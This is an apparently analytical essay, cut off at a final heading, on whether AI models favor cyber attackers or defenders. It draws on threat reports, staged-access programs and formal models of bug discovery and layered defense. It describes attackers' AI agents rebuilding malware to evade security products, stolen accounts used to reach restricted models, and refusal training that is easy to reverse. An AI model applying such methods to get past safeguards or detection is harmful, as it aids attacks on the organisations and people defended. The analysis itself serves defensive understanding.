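Agents are also helping some attackers recover from detection. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had agents watch for security products that recognized its malware, then rebuild the malware until those products no longer recognized it. Being caught therefore set the group back less, so it could tolerate more failures. Anthropic chose these cases because they were novel or notable, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

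### A criminal zero-day made with AI

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. Several well-known criminal groups had planned to use it against many victims at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, in a popular web-based tool for administering computers, but attackers still needed a valid username and password. Google alerted the tool's maker and thinks finding the exploit early may have prevented its use.

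Google has high confidence that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it does not believe the model was its own Gemini. The program contained long, textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. The score was harmless, since an exploit doesn't need one to work, but according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered with the exploit's use. It isn't clear whether the model or the criminals made those errors.

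Errors may have helped protect the victims here, which fits the argument, but the case is weak evidence of how often that happens, because investigators recognized the AI's work by its quirks and would be less likely to spot a program with fewer of them. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's group, told SiliconANGLE that there are probably many more AI-made zero-days than anyone has traced.

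### Keeping the most reliable models from attackers

The main reply to this argument is that attackers benefit from a reliable model only if they can use it. If a developer runs the model on its own computers and gives access to defenders but not attackers, even a general improvement in reliability can favor defense.

Developers limit misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests, running separate programs called classifiers that look for signs of misuse, and closing the accounts of people they catch. Google does all three for Gemini. These measures can be useful without stopping every attempt, because a blocked request or a closed account slows an attacker down and may expose the operation.

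Anthropic reports that the malicious cyber operations it found between December 2025 and August 2026 used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none used its more capable Mythos and Fable models. It credits safeguards that greatly reduce Mythos's ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the company can count only the misuse it detects and fewer people could use Mythos.

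These controls can also block defenders, who often make the same requests as attackers. Staged access addresses this by making permission depend on who is asking as well as what they ask for.

In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected defenders through a program called Project Glasswing. According to a Fortune article quoted in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, the company first held the model back for fear that criminals would exploit flaws before anyone patched them, then gave it a limited release so that defenders could fix long-standing bugs.

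OpenAI had announced a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber, before Glasswing, and extended it to thousands of people and organizations, CyberScoop reported. The program later became part of a wider initiative, Daybreak. OpenAI gives defenders more permissive tools if they verify their identity and accept closer oversight and limits on what they may do. Morris's *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* describes two tiers. Blue offers a general model with safeguards adjusted for authorized security work, while Red offers specialized models for riskier research. One of the Red models, GPT-5.6-Cyber, handles requests about vulnerabilities and exploits that general models often refuse.

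A program like this can leave out the defenders who need it most, such as a town government with no security team to apply. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidized access and support in September 2026. OpenAI plans to provide the access over six months and says the intended recipients include local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks and nonprofits.

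Vetting also makes a defender's account worth stealing. Anthropic found criminals trading access stolen from its customers, and one hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access. Another group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. Identity checks at sign-up therefore protect a model only if approved users keep their accounts secure.

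### What a head start buys

In the earlier example, attackers must spend $1 for every $10 the company spends on security. If a new model halves the cost of security work and only defenders have it, the ratio becomes 1 to 5. It returns to 1 to 10 once attackers have an equivalent model. Defenders then keep only the benefit of what they repaired or redesigned in the meantime.

The length of the head start therefore matters a lot. If defenders could remove a fifth of the remaining flaws each month, 11% of the original flaws would be left after ten months and 41% after four. If vetting and setup took the first two of those four months, 64% would be left. These percentages are invented and ignore the new flaws that programmers keep adding, but they illustrate how much a slow start can reduce the benefit of a short lead.

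Open-weight models limit the lead. Their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run the models privately. This helps people keep sensitive data in-house and do safety research that needs access to the weights. But AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer can then no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, even if it turns out to be dangerous, and that refusal training is often easy to reverse.

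AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, but on long attacks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. This pattern would be expected if open-weight models lag more in reliability than in skill. However, AISI treats the longer gap as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks, and it can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it lost track of the operation.

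Barry reached a similar estimate in a later analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using different tests and the newer GLM-5.3. Because the methods differ, the two estimates can't show whether the gap has changed since July.

Open-weight models can also make up for lower reliability with lower prices. AISI calculated that a long run on one of its test networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. By the cost-per-success formula, a model that costs $1.19 per run and succeeds once in 71 tries is about as cheap as one that costs $85 per run and always succeeds. The price advantage disappears if the cheap model can't complete the attack at all or if every failure alerts the defenders. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far than older closed models on The Last Ones, so an attacker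 using it might never succeed.

Open-weight models are already good enough for some tasks. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Lohn points out that a better model gives no advantage when a task is simple enough for a worse one. Restricting access to the newest model doesn't prevent attacks that older open-weight models can carry out.

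Restrictions on the best AI models do less to protect small organizations with weak defenses. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 shortly before its developer was due to publish the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the latest closed models. On The Last Ones, a 32-step test, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, as TechInformed reported. Yet the agencies judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. A bank with strong defenses may still gain several months from restrictions on the best models, but a clinic with an unmonitored network and old software gains much less, because the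 model that can break into it may already be available to download.

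## The view that reliability helps both sides equally until something breaks the symmetry

Attackers and defenders search the same programs for flaws, often with the same tools. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026) reports that Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and predicts that attackers will search with such models too. If a more reliable tool speeds up both searches, the two effects might cancel.

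In some mathematical models, reliability helps attackers and defenders equally, but only under strict conditions. The models are most useful for showing which differences between the two sides matter.

### Anderson's theorem

In the early 2000s, programmers argued about whether publishing a program's source code makes it more secure. Supporters expected more people to find and fix flaws, while opponents expected attackers to find them first. Ross Anderson proved in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) that, under standard assumptions, publication makes no difference in the long run because it helps attackers and defenders equally. The proof applies to anything that makes flaws easier or harder to find, so it also covers an AI tool that overlooks fewer flaws.

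Suppose a program has many bugs, and each random test has a small probability E_i of hitting bug i. Testers remove every bug they hit. The chance that bug i survives t tests is then exp(−E_i·t). The program's failure rate is the chance that the next test hits a remaining bug. To find it, multiply each bug's chance of still being there by its chance of being hit, and add up the results:

failure rate after t tests = Σ E_i·exp(−E_i·t).

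An attacker who probes the program in the same way will find flaws at the same rate.

With a single bug, this rate falls exponentially. A large program improves much more slowly, because testing removes the easy bugs and leaves the hard ones. After 1,000 tests, a bug that one test in ten would hit is almost certainly gone. A bug that one test in a million would hit is almost certainly still there, but it rarely causes a failure. Most failures come from bugs that about one test in 1,000 would hit. If the program has about as many bugs at each level of difficulty (as many between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 as between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000), the failure rate is approximately

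K/t,

where K is a constant that depends on the initial quality of the code. In calculus terms, the number of bugs with rates near ε is proportional to K/ε, and the sum becomes ∫ε·(K/ε)·exp(−ε·t)dε = K/t.

Brady, Anderson and Ball derived this result with methods from statistical physics in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (1999). They wanted to explain why software needs at least 10,000 hours of testing to run for 10,000 hours between failures, a pattern the engineer Adams had found in the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems. Adams's data fit the assumed spread of difficulty over several orders of magnitude. The distribution was steeper among the bugs that were easiest to trigger, which implies even slower progress early in testing.

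The formula also implies that every tenfold increase in testing finds about the same number of additional bugs, roughly 2.3K. Research on fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash, shows similar diminishing returns. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment in which the amount of code the fuzzer reached grew logarithmically. *UltraFuzz* (2020) describes Böhme and colleagues' proposed empirical law that finding the same bugs twice as fast takes twice as many machines, but finding linearly more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines. *UltraFuzz* also reports a possible exception, since its coordinated machines sped up the search more than proportionally.

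Now make every bug λ times harder to find, for testers and attackers alike, from the start. Each test hits bug i with probability E_i/λ, and the failure rate becomes

Σ (E_i/λ)·exp(−E_i·t/λ) = (1/λ)·K/(t/λ) = K/t.

The λ cancels. Each remaining bug is harder for an attacker to hit, but the testers had the same difficulty and left more bugs behind. A better search tool corresponds to a λ below 1, and the same cancellation applies. (In the main text of the 2002 paper, the formula for the failure rate lacks the factor E_i, and λ once multiplies where it should divide. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent* (2005) corrects that λ, and the appendix to both versions includes the missing factor. The conclusion is unaffected.)

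If testers have the source code and attackers don't, only the attackers' chance of finding a flaw drops by a factor of λ. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between three and five for mature systems. AI may reduce it. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* predicts that attackers will concentrate on open-source software at first, because flaws are easier to find in source code, but that AI tools will soon be able to find flaws in shipped products without the source code. Secrecy would then protect software companies less.

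Anderson's proof assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to work, that the bugs are independent and identically distributed, and that people discover them at random. It also assumes that the maker fixes each bug as soon as someone finds it, without introducing new ones. Anderson compares this result to an economic theorem showing that several quite different kinds of auction raise the same revenue under ideal conditions. In practice, governments have raised very different sums from similar auctions of radio spectrum. The economic theorem is useful because it shows which conditions matter, and Anderson intended the security theorem to do the same.

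### When search suddenly improves

Anderson's cancellation holds only if searching for bugs was equally hard throughout a program's history, but AI tools arrive when most important software is already years old. The following example applies the formula to that situation, using invented numbers.

Suppose K is 10 and testers have searched a program for 10,000 hours. The failure rate is 10/10,000, so an attacker needs 1,000 hours on average to find a flaw. A new tool then makes everyone's search ten times as efficient. Nobody has removed any more bugs yet, so the failure rate jumps tenfold and an attacker needs only 100 hours. Each further hour of testing does the work of ten old ones, so after s more hours of search with repair, the rate is

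10K/(10,000 + 10s) = K/(1,000 + s).

It returns to its old level when s reaches 9,000.

| Hours of search with the new tool, with repair | Failure rate compared with the old level | Attacker's average search per flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | 100 hours |
| 1,000 | 5 times | 200 hours |
| 4,000 | 2 times | 500 hours |
| 9,000 | the same | 1,000 hours |

One machine would take about a year to run those 9,000 hours, but 100 machines could finish in four days if the maker could repair flaws that fast. Testers would find about 23 bugs in those hours, compared with six using the old tool.

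Even then, defenders are worse off than if nobody had the new tool. With the old tool, 9,000 more hours of testing would have raised the attacker's average search time to 1,900 hours instead of restoring it to 1,000. The relative difference shrinks as testing continues but never disappears. A tool that is neutral in the long run can therefore favor offense for years if testing or repair is slow.

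Defenders can reduce the jump in the failure rate by searching privately before attackers get the tool. In the table, this means attackers start on a later row. With 1,000 hours of private search, the failure rate rises fivefold instead of tenfold when the tool becomes public. With 4,000 hours it doubles, and with 9,000 it doesn't rise. The first hours help most because they remove the easiest bugs, which attackers would find first. After 1,000 hours of private search, attackers still using the old tool also need 2,000 hours per flaw instead of 1,000.

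Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a private search of this kind. Anthropic reported that it had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company warns that the transition "may be tumultuous" but thinks powerful models will eventually help defenders more than attackers.

Anderson's formula supports the warning but not the long-term prediction. Anthropic makes that prediction because it expects defenders to use the models to fix bugs before new code ships. Attackers usually can't search unreleased code, so defenders can search each new version first. The long-term advantage would come from this timing and not from model quality alone.

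### What breaks the symmetry

Anderson's most extreme exception is a system with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. Because there are so many, an attacker needs only about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who searches for a million hours finds about 1,000 bugs, but has only a 0.1% chance of finding the one the attacker will use. Fixing those 1,000 bugs raises the attacker's average search from 1,000 hours to 1,001.

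The bugs in this system are independent and the defender can fix each one immediately, but the symmetry fails because all the bugs are equally hard to find. In the K/t model, testing removes the bugs an attacker would be most likely to find, while here it removes bugs that an attacker is no more likely to find than the remaining ones.

A much better search tool makes defenders worse off at first. If everyone's search becomes 1,000 times as efficient, the attacker needs only one hour to find a bug. Defenders then have to search for about 6.9 million hours, fixing the bugs they find, to get the attacker back to 1,000 hours, when 1,000 bugs remain. Another 6.9 million hours would leave only about one bug, which an attacker would need a million hours to find. So a large stock of obscure flaws favors attackers until search is good enough to find nearly all of them.

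The theorem's assumption that bugs are repaired immediately is also far from reality. Anderson notes that IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time customers reported them. Some vendors released patches only after television coverage, and one spent a nine-month notice period arguing about which department was to blame. More efficient search adds to the repair work, as the 23 bugs in the earlier example show. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) argues that AI can increase the number of reports at machine speed, but that open-source maintainers' capacity to check reports, fix bugs and release patches doesn't grow automatically. In the simulations of *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026), where new flaws keep appearing and repair teams have limited capacity, faster discovery alone is not a sufficient defense.

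Even equal improvements in attack and defense can leave defenders worse off. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which each flaw attracts attackers, who attract more attackers, until defenders find and patch it. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than the rate at which defenders discover a flaw, and also more slowly than their patching rate minus the rate at which new flaws arrive.

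In the model's example, the crowd of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15, defenders discover flaws at 0.25, and the net patching rate is 0.20. Attackers exploit each flaw 34 times on average. Doubling the rates at which attackers arrive and at which defenders discover and patch flaws raises net patching to 1.20 and discovery to 0.50, but it also raises the crowd's growth rate to 0.55. The average number of exploits per flaw becomes infinite because the crowd now grows faster than defenders discover flaws.

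Doubling the attackers' recruitment rate more than doubles their growth rate, because growth is recruitment minus departures. In the original example, each attacker recruits others at a rate of 0.40 and leaves at a rate of 0.25. Doubling recruitment to 0.80 while departures stay the same raises the growth rate from 0.15 to 0.55. Defenders would have to multiply their rates by more than 2.2 to keep up. The average is infinite because rare flaws stay open for a very long time while the crowd keeps growing. It stays finite in another version of the model, where attackers gradually lose interest. The infinite average is therefore not a realistic forecast, but the example shows that an equal improvement can move the defenders' bottleneck from patching to discovery. Cosandal and colleagues prove that the best split of a fixed defensive budget makes the discovery rate equal to the net patching rate.

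The two sides differ in some ways even before a flaw is repaired. Attackers who find a flaw still have to write an exploit, while defenders can often fix it without one. The Schneier on Security post *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* reports that the security company Aisle found the same vulnerabilities as Mythos using older, cheaper public models. It concludes that finding flaws to fix them is easier for AI than finding and exploiting them. The post predicts that this advantage for defenders will shrink as models improve.

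Suppose a tool finds 80% of flaws and can write a working exploit for a quarter of those. Defenders can then repair 80% of flaws, while attackers can use at most 20%. If the tool's success rate at writing exploits rises to three quarters, attackers can use up to 60%, while defenders only get better at confirming reports. Finding more flaws doesn't have this lopsided effect, so the benefit to each side depends on which step becomes more reliable.

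Related bugs can help either side. Many of the operating-system flaws reported in the early 2000s were stack overflows, in which a program writes too much data into a small area of memory. At first this helped attackers, who could build one test program and try it everywhere. Later, defenders developed tools that blocked many such attacks at once. By contrast, Anderson recalls that the security processors banks use to protect cash-card PINs had attracted little attention for most of their roughly 20 years in use. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

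In the theorem, failures become rarer as testing continues, but Anderson points out that new code will cause most of a growing program's failures. If a company adds features quickly enough, the new bugs can cancel the gains from fixing old ones. AI that speeds up both programming and testing could therefore leave software no more secure unless the new code has fewer flaws to begin with.

Testers also differ in skill, motivation and what they look at. Anderson observes that software can seem very reliable after one person has tested it for a long time, but a second tester may then quickly find several bugs. Hostile testers are often the most effective. When Sky-TV encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany who could no longer get it legally worked hard to break the encryption. A defender who searches with only one AI model may similarly miss flaws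 that an attacker finds with another.

Anderson applied the formula to Windows and the free operating system Linux. At the time, Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so it should have been tested much more and been 10 to 20 times as reliable. Yet people reported about 50 vulnerabilities a year in each. Anderson inferred that Linux made up the difference through better initial code or more effective testing. The comparison is rough because reported flaws are not the same as remaining flaws, but it illustrates how much K and the quality of testing can matter.

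Defenders may also have too little reason to search for bugs. Companies often gain more by releasing a product early than by fixing every bug, and users may leave testing to one another. The economist Hal Varian analyzed cases in which security depends on everyone's combined effort, on the defender who works hardest or on the one who works least. When it depends on combined effort, people contribute less than would be best for the group. A better tool makes contributing easier, but people are still tempted to leave the work to others.

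### Why more investment can favor offense first and defense later

Tools that make search more efficient have much the same effect as larger budgets. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides invest more. It starts from a contest success function, F(A, D), which gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. Success might mean the territory an army captures or the number of zero-days a hacker acquires.

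They measure the balance in two ways. One measure is the attacker's expected success at a fixed ratio of investments. The other, the ratio-for-success, is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that gives the attacker a chosen level of success:

D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*}.

A higher ratio-for-success means that attacking is relatively cheap. The ratio is the defender's cost divided by the attacker's, so a value of 10 means the attacker spends $1 for every $10 the defender spends.

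Earlier writers on military strategy often treated the ratio of attack spending to defense spending needed for a successful attack as fixed, so that an attacker who needs $3 million to beat a $1 million defense would need $6 million to beat a $2 million one. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the ratio can change with the size of the investments. For example, a wall along half a border does little to stop an army that can go around it, so doubling the spending to wall the whole border makes the defense far more than twice as effective.

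Zero-days behave in a similar way in their model. There are N flaws, and the attacker can use only those that the defender hasn't found. To see the pattern, suppose there are 100 flaws and each side independently finds any given one with probability x. A flaw is usable if the attacker finds it and the defender doesn't, which has probability x·(1 − x). The expected number of usable flaws is therefore

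N·x·(1 − x).

If both sides find 10% of 100 flaws, the attacker has nine usable ones. That number rises to 25 if both find 50%, then falls back to nine if both find 90%. Investment helps the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws, and later helps the defender, because few flaws remain that only the attacker could know about. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern "OD-scaling", short for offensive-then-defensive scaling.

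Their own formula allows the two sides to invest different amounts. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left, so the expected number of usable flaws is

min(N, A)·(N − min(N, D))/N.

When both sides invest the same amount, with A = D = x·N, the formula again gives N·x·(1 − x). It also gives the ratio-for-success, which is the defender's spending divided by what the attacker must spend to get one usable flaw on average. With 100 flaws, the attacker must spend 1.1 units if the defender spends 10, 2 units if the defender spends 50, and 10 units if the defender spends 90. The ratios are 9, 25 and 9. As the defender's spending rises from 10 to 50 units, the attacker must spend more to break in, but the balance moves toward offense because the defender's spending rises proportionally faster.

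An attacker needs only one usable flaw. If each side finds 90% of the 100 flaws, the attacker has nine usable flaws on average and almost certainly has at least one. If each side finds 99%, the chance of having at least one is still about 63%. It falls below 10% only when each side finds about 99.9%. A defender who needs to keep out every capable attacker must therefore get far past the turning point at 50%.

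The downturn also depends on how many flaws defenders repair. Attackers can use a flaw until users install a patch, but the model treats it as useless to them once a defender has found it. If defenders repair a share r of the flaws they find, the number of usable flaws becomes N·x·(1 − r·x), which peaks at x = 1/(2r). If they repair half, the number keeps rising until both sides have found every flaw, so more search never helps defenders overall.

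| Share of 100 flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders repair all they find | Usable flaws if they repair half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that no new flaws appear and that effort produces results at a constant rate. They find that moderate changes to these assumptions don't remove the basic pattern. If the two sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender benefits. When each side finds 50 of 100 flaws, the attacker has 25 usable flaws if discoveries are unrelated, but only ten if the defender has found 80% of what the attacker found. Highly optimized tools might overlap more in the flaws they find than human experts do, so automation could help defenders even before they find most flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider the short-term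 effect of automated search ambiguous, but they expect the long-term effect to favor defense decisively if defenders can find a large majority of flaws and do so faster than programmers add new ones.

How quickly the share of flaws found rises with effort depends on how much the flaws differ in difficulty. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple model, searchers find 90 of 100 flaws with 90 units of effort. If they search at random and often find the same flaws again, they find only 59 with the same effort and need about 230 units to find 90.

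If flaws vary as widely in difficulty as Anderson assumes, defenders never reach saturation. When both sides start from scratch and search for the same length of time, the expected number of flaws that only the attacker has found is K·ln 2, or about 0.69K, however long they search. If K is 10, that is about seven flaws after 1,000 hours and still about seven after a million. By then both sides have found the easy flaws and are starting to find different harder ones. Equal growth in search therefore favors neither side, as Anderson's theorem suggests. If there were instead a limited number of equally difficult flaws, the same growth would favor offense first and defense later.

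In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) prove a related result about attacks on AI systems, such as manipulative prompts. Suppose there are N possible attacks, defenders find each unresolved attack with probability at least ε in every round of testing, and repairs work and last. Defenders then eventually stop all N attacks, and the chance that any remain after t rounds is at most N·(1 − ε)^t.

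The time defenders need depends less on the number of attacks than on how hard they are to discover. If ε is 1%, defenders need at most about 920 rounds to be 99% sure of having stopped 100 attacks, and 1,840 rounds for a million. If ε is one in a billion per hour, as in Anderson's system with a million bugs, reaching the same confidence takes 18 billion hours.

The guarantee weakens if the number of possible attacks keeps growing, for example because a model accepts longer and longer inputs. Defenders can eventually stop any particular attack, but there may always be others they haven't stopped yet. Similarly, a company that keeps adding code may eventually fix each flaw but always have others left to fix.

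### How many more attacks can layered defenses stop?

An attacker who has found a usable flaw may still have to get past other layers of defense. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates how well such layers hold up when AI greatly increases the number of attacks. Suppose a target has n defenses and each fails with probability p, independently of the others. One attack gets through with probability p^n, and the chance that at least one of N independent attacks succeeds is

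L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N.

When the risk is small, this is approximately N·p^n. The risk grows in proportion to the number of attacks but falls exponentially with the number of layers. In one of Lohn's examples, a target has ten layers of defense that each fail 43% of the time. Five attacks together have about a 0.1% chance of breaking in. To keep the risk that low against five million attacks, the defender needs only 17 more layers of the same quality, or the same ten layers with a failure rate of about 11% each.

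If every layer costs the same, the defender's spending rises less than threefold while the attacker has to make a million times as many attempts. This is a much better result for defenders than anything in Anderson's model. But Lohn notes that layers also have drawbacks that don't appear in a security budget, because they can slow down computers and annoy users.

The formula also shows why better attacks are more dangerous than more attacks. The probability p depends on both the attacker's skill and the quality of the defense. If more reliable attack tools raise p from 43% to 60% at each of ten layers, the risk rises as much as it would with 28 times as many attacks. If a better defensive tool lowers p by the same proportion, the risk falls by a factor of 28. Layers therefore protect very well against more attacks, but equal improvements in the reliability of both sides' tools can still cancel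 out.

Speed follows a similar pattern. In another version of the model, each defense only delays the intruder while defenders try to detect the attack. If detection and attack both become faster by the same factor, each attack is as likely to succeed as before, but attackers can make more attempts in the same time. When detection and attack are evenly matched, about 14 additional layers of defense offset a millionfold increase in both speeds. A change in relative speed matters more. If attackers become twice as fast as defenders, the defender needs about twice as many layers to keep each attack's chance of success the same. Defenders can deliberately slow some actions, for instance by requiring a person's approval or locking an account after failed logins.

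These results depend heavily on the layers failing independently. Lohn uses the same average failure rate for every layer and shows that this simplification is cautious, because unequal layers with the same average are harder to get through. But it doesn't account for weaknesses that the layers share. Suppose a target has 20 independent layers that each fail 43% of the time. A thousand attacks then have about a 0.005% chance of producing a break-in. If each attack also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bypassing every layer, for example through a stolen administrator's password, the chance of a break-in rises to 63%, and adding more layers of the same kind doesn't reduce it. A defender in this position gains more from removing the shared weakness than from buying another product.

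Attacks may not be independent of one another either, which helps defenders. Worms and networks of hijacked computers can attack a target thousands of times, but they repeat the same technique, so the attempts usually all fail or all succeed. Lohn's calculation assumes that AI will make each attempt original, so it overstates the danger if many agents run the same model and try the same techniques.

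Attackers who learn from failure are a greater problem. In Lohn's extreme case, each defense stops the first attempt but shows the attacker how to beat it on the second. An attacker then needs only two attempts per layer, or 20 for ten layers. More generally, if a defense stays broken once an attacker has beaten it, the average number of failed attempts before the last layer falls is

n·(1 − p)/p.

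The number of attempts an attacker needs now grows in proportion to the number of layers instead of exponentially, so the defense depends on catching the attacker in time. In Lohn's example, 15 layers that each fail 5% of the time take 285 attempts to break. If defenders have a 5% chance of detecting each attempt, and repair every broken layer when they do, the chance that at least one of 100,000 separate attackers gets through is just under 5%. Doubling either the number of layers or the detection rate cuts that chance to about one in 100 million, while doubling the number of attackers only doubles it.

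With a detection rate of 1% instead of 5%, the same 15 layers almost certainly fail. A single attacker has about a 6% chance of getting through unnoticed, and ten attackers have a 44% chance that at least one does. A more reliable attack agent that makes less noise could cause this change without any new way to break a layer, and better monitoring could reverse it.

Lohn's model also assumes that attackers keep what they learn to themselves. If they share it, one attacker can start where another was caught, unless the defender has already repaired the broken layers. But sharing is risky, because defenders may be listening and fix the weakness. The model also leaves out a corresponding advantage for defenders. When they reset a password or patch a flaw after one attack, they stop every other attacker who was relying on that password or flaw.

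## Do attackers and defenders find the same flaws, and do they run out?

A repair hurts an attacker only if it removes a flaw that the attacker is using or would have found. If a program has 50 flaws and a spy agency gets in through one of them, its maker has a 20% chance of shutting the agency out by fixing ten at random. If the program has 5,000 flaws, the chance is 0.2%, and the agency could probably find another way in even if its flaw were fixed.

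Garfinkel and Dafoe expect a decisive advantage for defenders who can find a large majority of flaws, but in Anderson's system with a million obscure bugs, fixing 1,000 of them hardly matters. We can't determine from mathematical models which case is closer to reality, so researchers have studied whether people report fewer flaws as programs age and how often two searchers independently find the same one. Exploit prices also offer clues, but they are harder to interpret.

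### Sparse or dense

In 2014, the security expert Dan Geer suggested that the US government could buy every zero-day at ten times the market price, according to Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools*. This could work only if flaws are sparse. According to *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart (2017), Geer thought there were few enough flaws for the government to corner the market, while Bruce Schneier thought there were so many that two searchers would rarely find the same ones. At $1 million each, 300 flaws would cost $300 million and 300,000 would cost $300 billion.

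Katie Moussouris, then chief policy officer of HackerOne, objected to Geer's plan for another reason. HackerOne runs bug bounties, which pay researchers for reporting flaws to the software's maker. She expected the plan's high prices to draw people away from writing tools that find flaws, because they could earn a living by selling flaws instead.

Nobody can count the flaws that remain in a program. Ablon and Bogart cite estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per 1,000 lines of code, and a tenth or a hundredth of that after thorough review. Many of those bugs have no effect on security. They also cite a study of the OpenBSD operating system that found at most 0.033 reported vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines. At that rate, a program with ten million lines would have 330 reported vulnerabilities. The true number could be much higher, because reported vulnerabilities include only those that somebody found.

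The overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of the total number of flaws. If two teams each find 50 flaws and five are the same, the second team found a tenth of the first team's flaws. If both searched at random, the second team probably found about a tenth of all the flaws, so there are about 500. Real searches find easy flaws first, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The teams may also use different methods that rarely lead to the same flaws, which makes the estimate too high. A low overlap can therefore mean either that there are many flaws or that the two sides look in different places.

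### Does repair use up the flaws?

If repair uses up the supply of flaws, people should report fewer of them in a version of a program as that version ages. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, tested this with a US government database from May 2003. Reports for four operating systems, with 39 to 111 reported flaws each, showed no clear decline after release. Rescorla then grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, and found a clearly significant decline only for flaws from 1999.

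Combining all 1,391 usable flaws did show a decline, with a half-life of roughly three years. Rescorla thinks this figure overstates the benefit of repair, because many of the programs were too new to contain old flaws. The data were compatible with no depletion.

This led Rescorla to question whether finding and publishing flaws did any good. Publication lets every attacker exploit a flaw on machines that still lack the patch. Let C_pub be the cost of those attacks, C_priv the extra cost of secret attacks if an attacker finds the flaw first, and p the chance that an attacker would find it if the first finder kept quiet. Publication reduces the expected damage only if

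p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If public attacks cost $1 million and secret ones would add $250,000, p must exceed 80%. If p is only 13%, secret attacks would have to cost nearly seven times as much as public ones.

Rescorla's argument has exceptions. Fixing a flaw without revealing it may prevent a wave of public attacks, and faster patching makes such a wave smaller. If attackers are already using the flaw, publishing it has an immediate benefit. Rescorla also exempts research into new classes of flaws and into finding flaws automatically, so the argument doesn't count against investing in AI tools for defenders.

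The evidence for a constant supply is also weak. A sample of 39 or 111 flaws can easily hide a slow decline, and Rescorla could not measure how hard people were searching. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, followed OpenBSD through 7.5 years and 15 versions and separated old code from new. This matters because flaws added by new features can hide the depletion of old ones. They found that 62% of the reported vulnerabilities were already in the code when the study began, and strong statistical evidence that reports decreased.

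In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and added nine years of Firefox. Both became more secure over time, although developers did not necessarily write more secure code than before. This suggests that fixing flaws can reduce the number left in well-maintained software, at least judging by reported flaws.

The number of flaws reported depends on the people searching as well as on the software. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010), a study of a decade of vulnerabilities, found that factors outside the software influenced the rate of discovery much more than the software's quality did. A drop in reports may mean that people have lost interest or that their methods have stopped finding anything new.

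The recent jump in reports fits this second explanation. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) says that reported vulnerabilities have "skyrocketed" over the past year in almost every major operating system and popular application. Programmers can't have added all those flaws in a year, so older methods must have missed many of them. The earlier studies probably measured the depletion of flaws that people could find with the tools of the time. Better AI tools can find more of the remaining flaws, which gives defenders a new supply to work through.

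### How often two searchers find the same flaw

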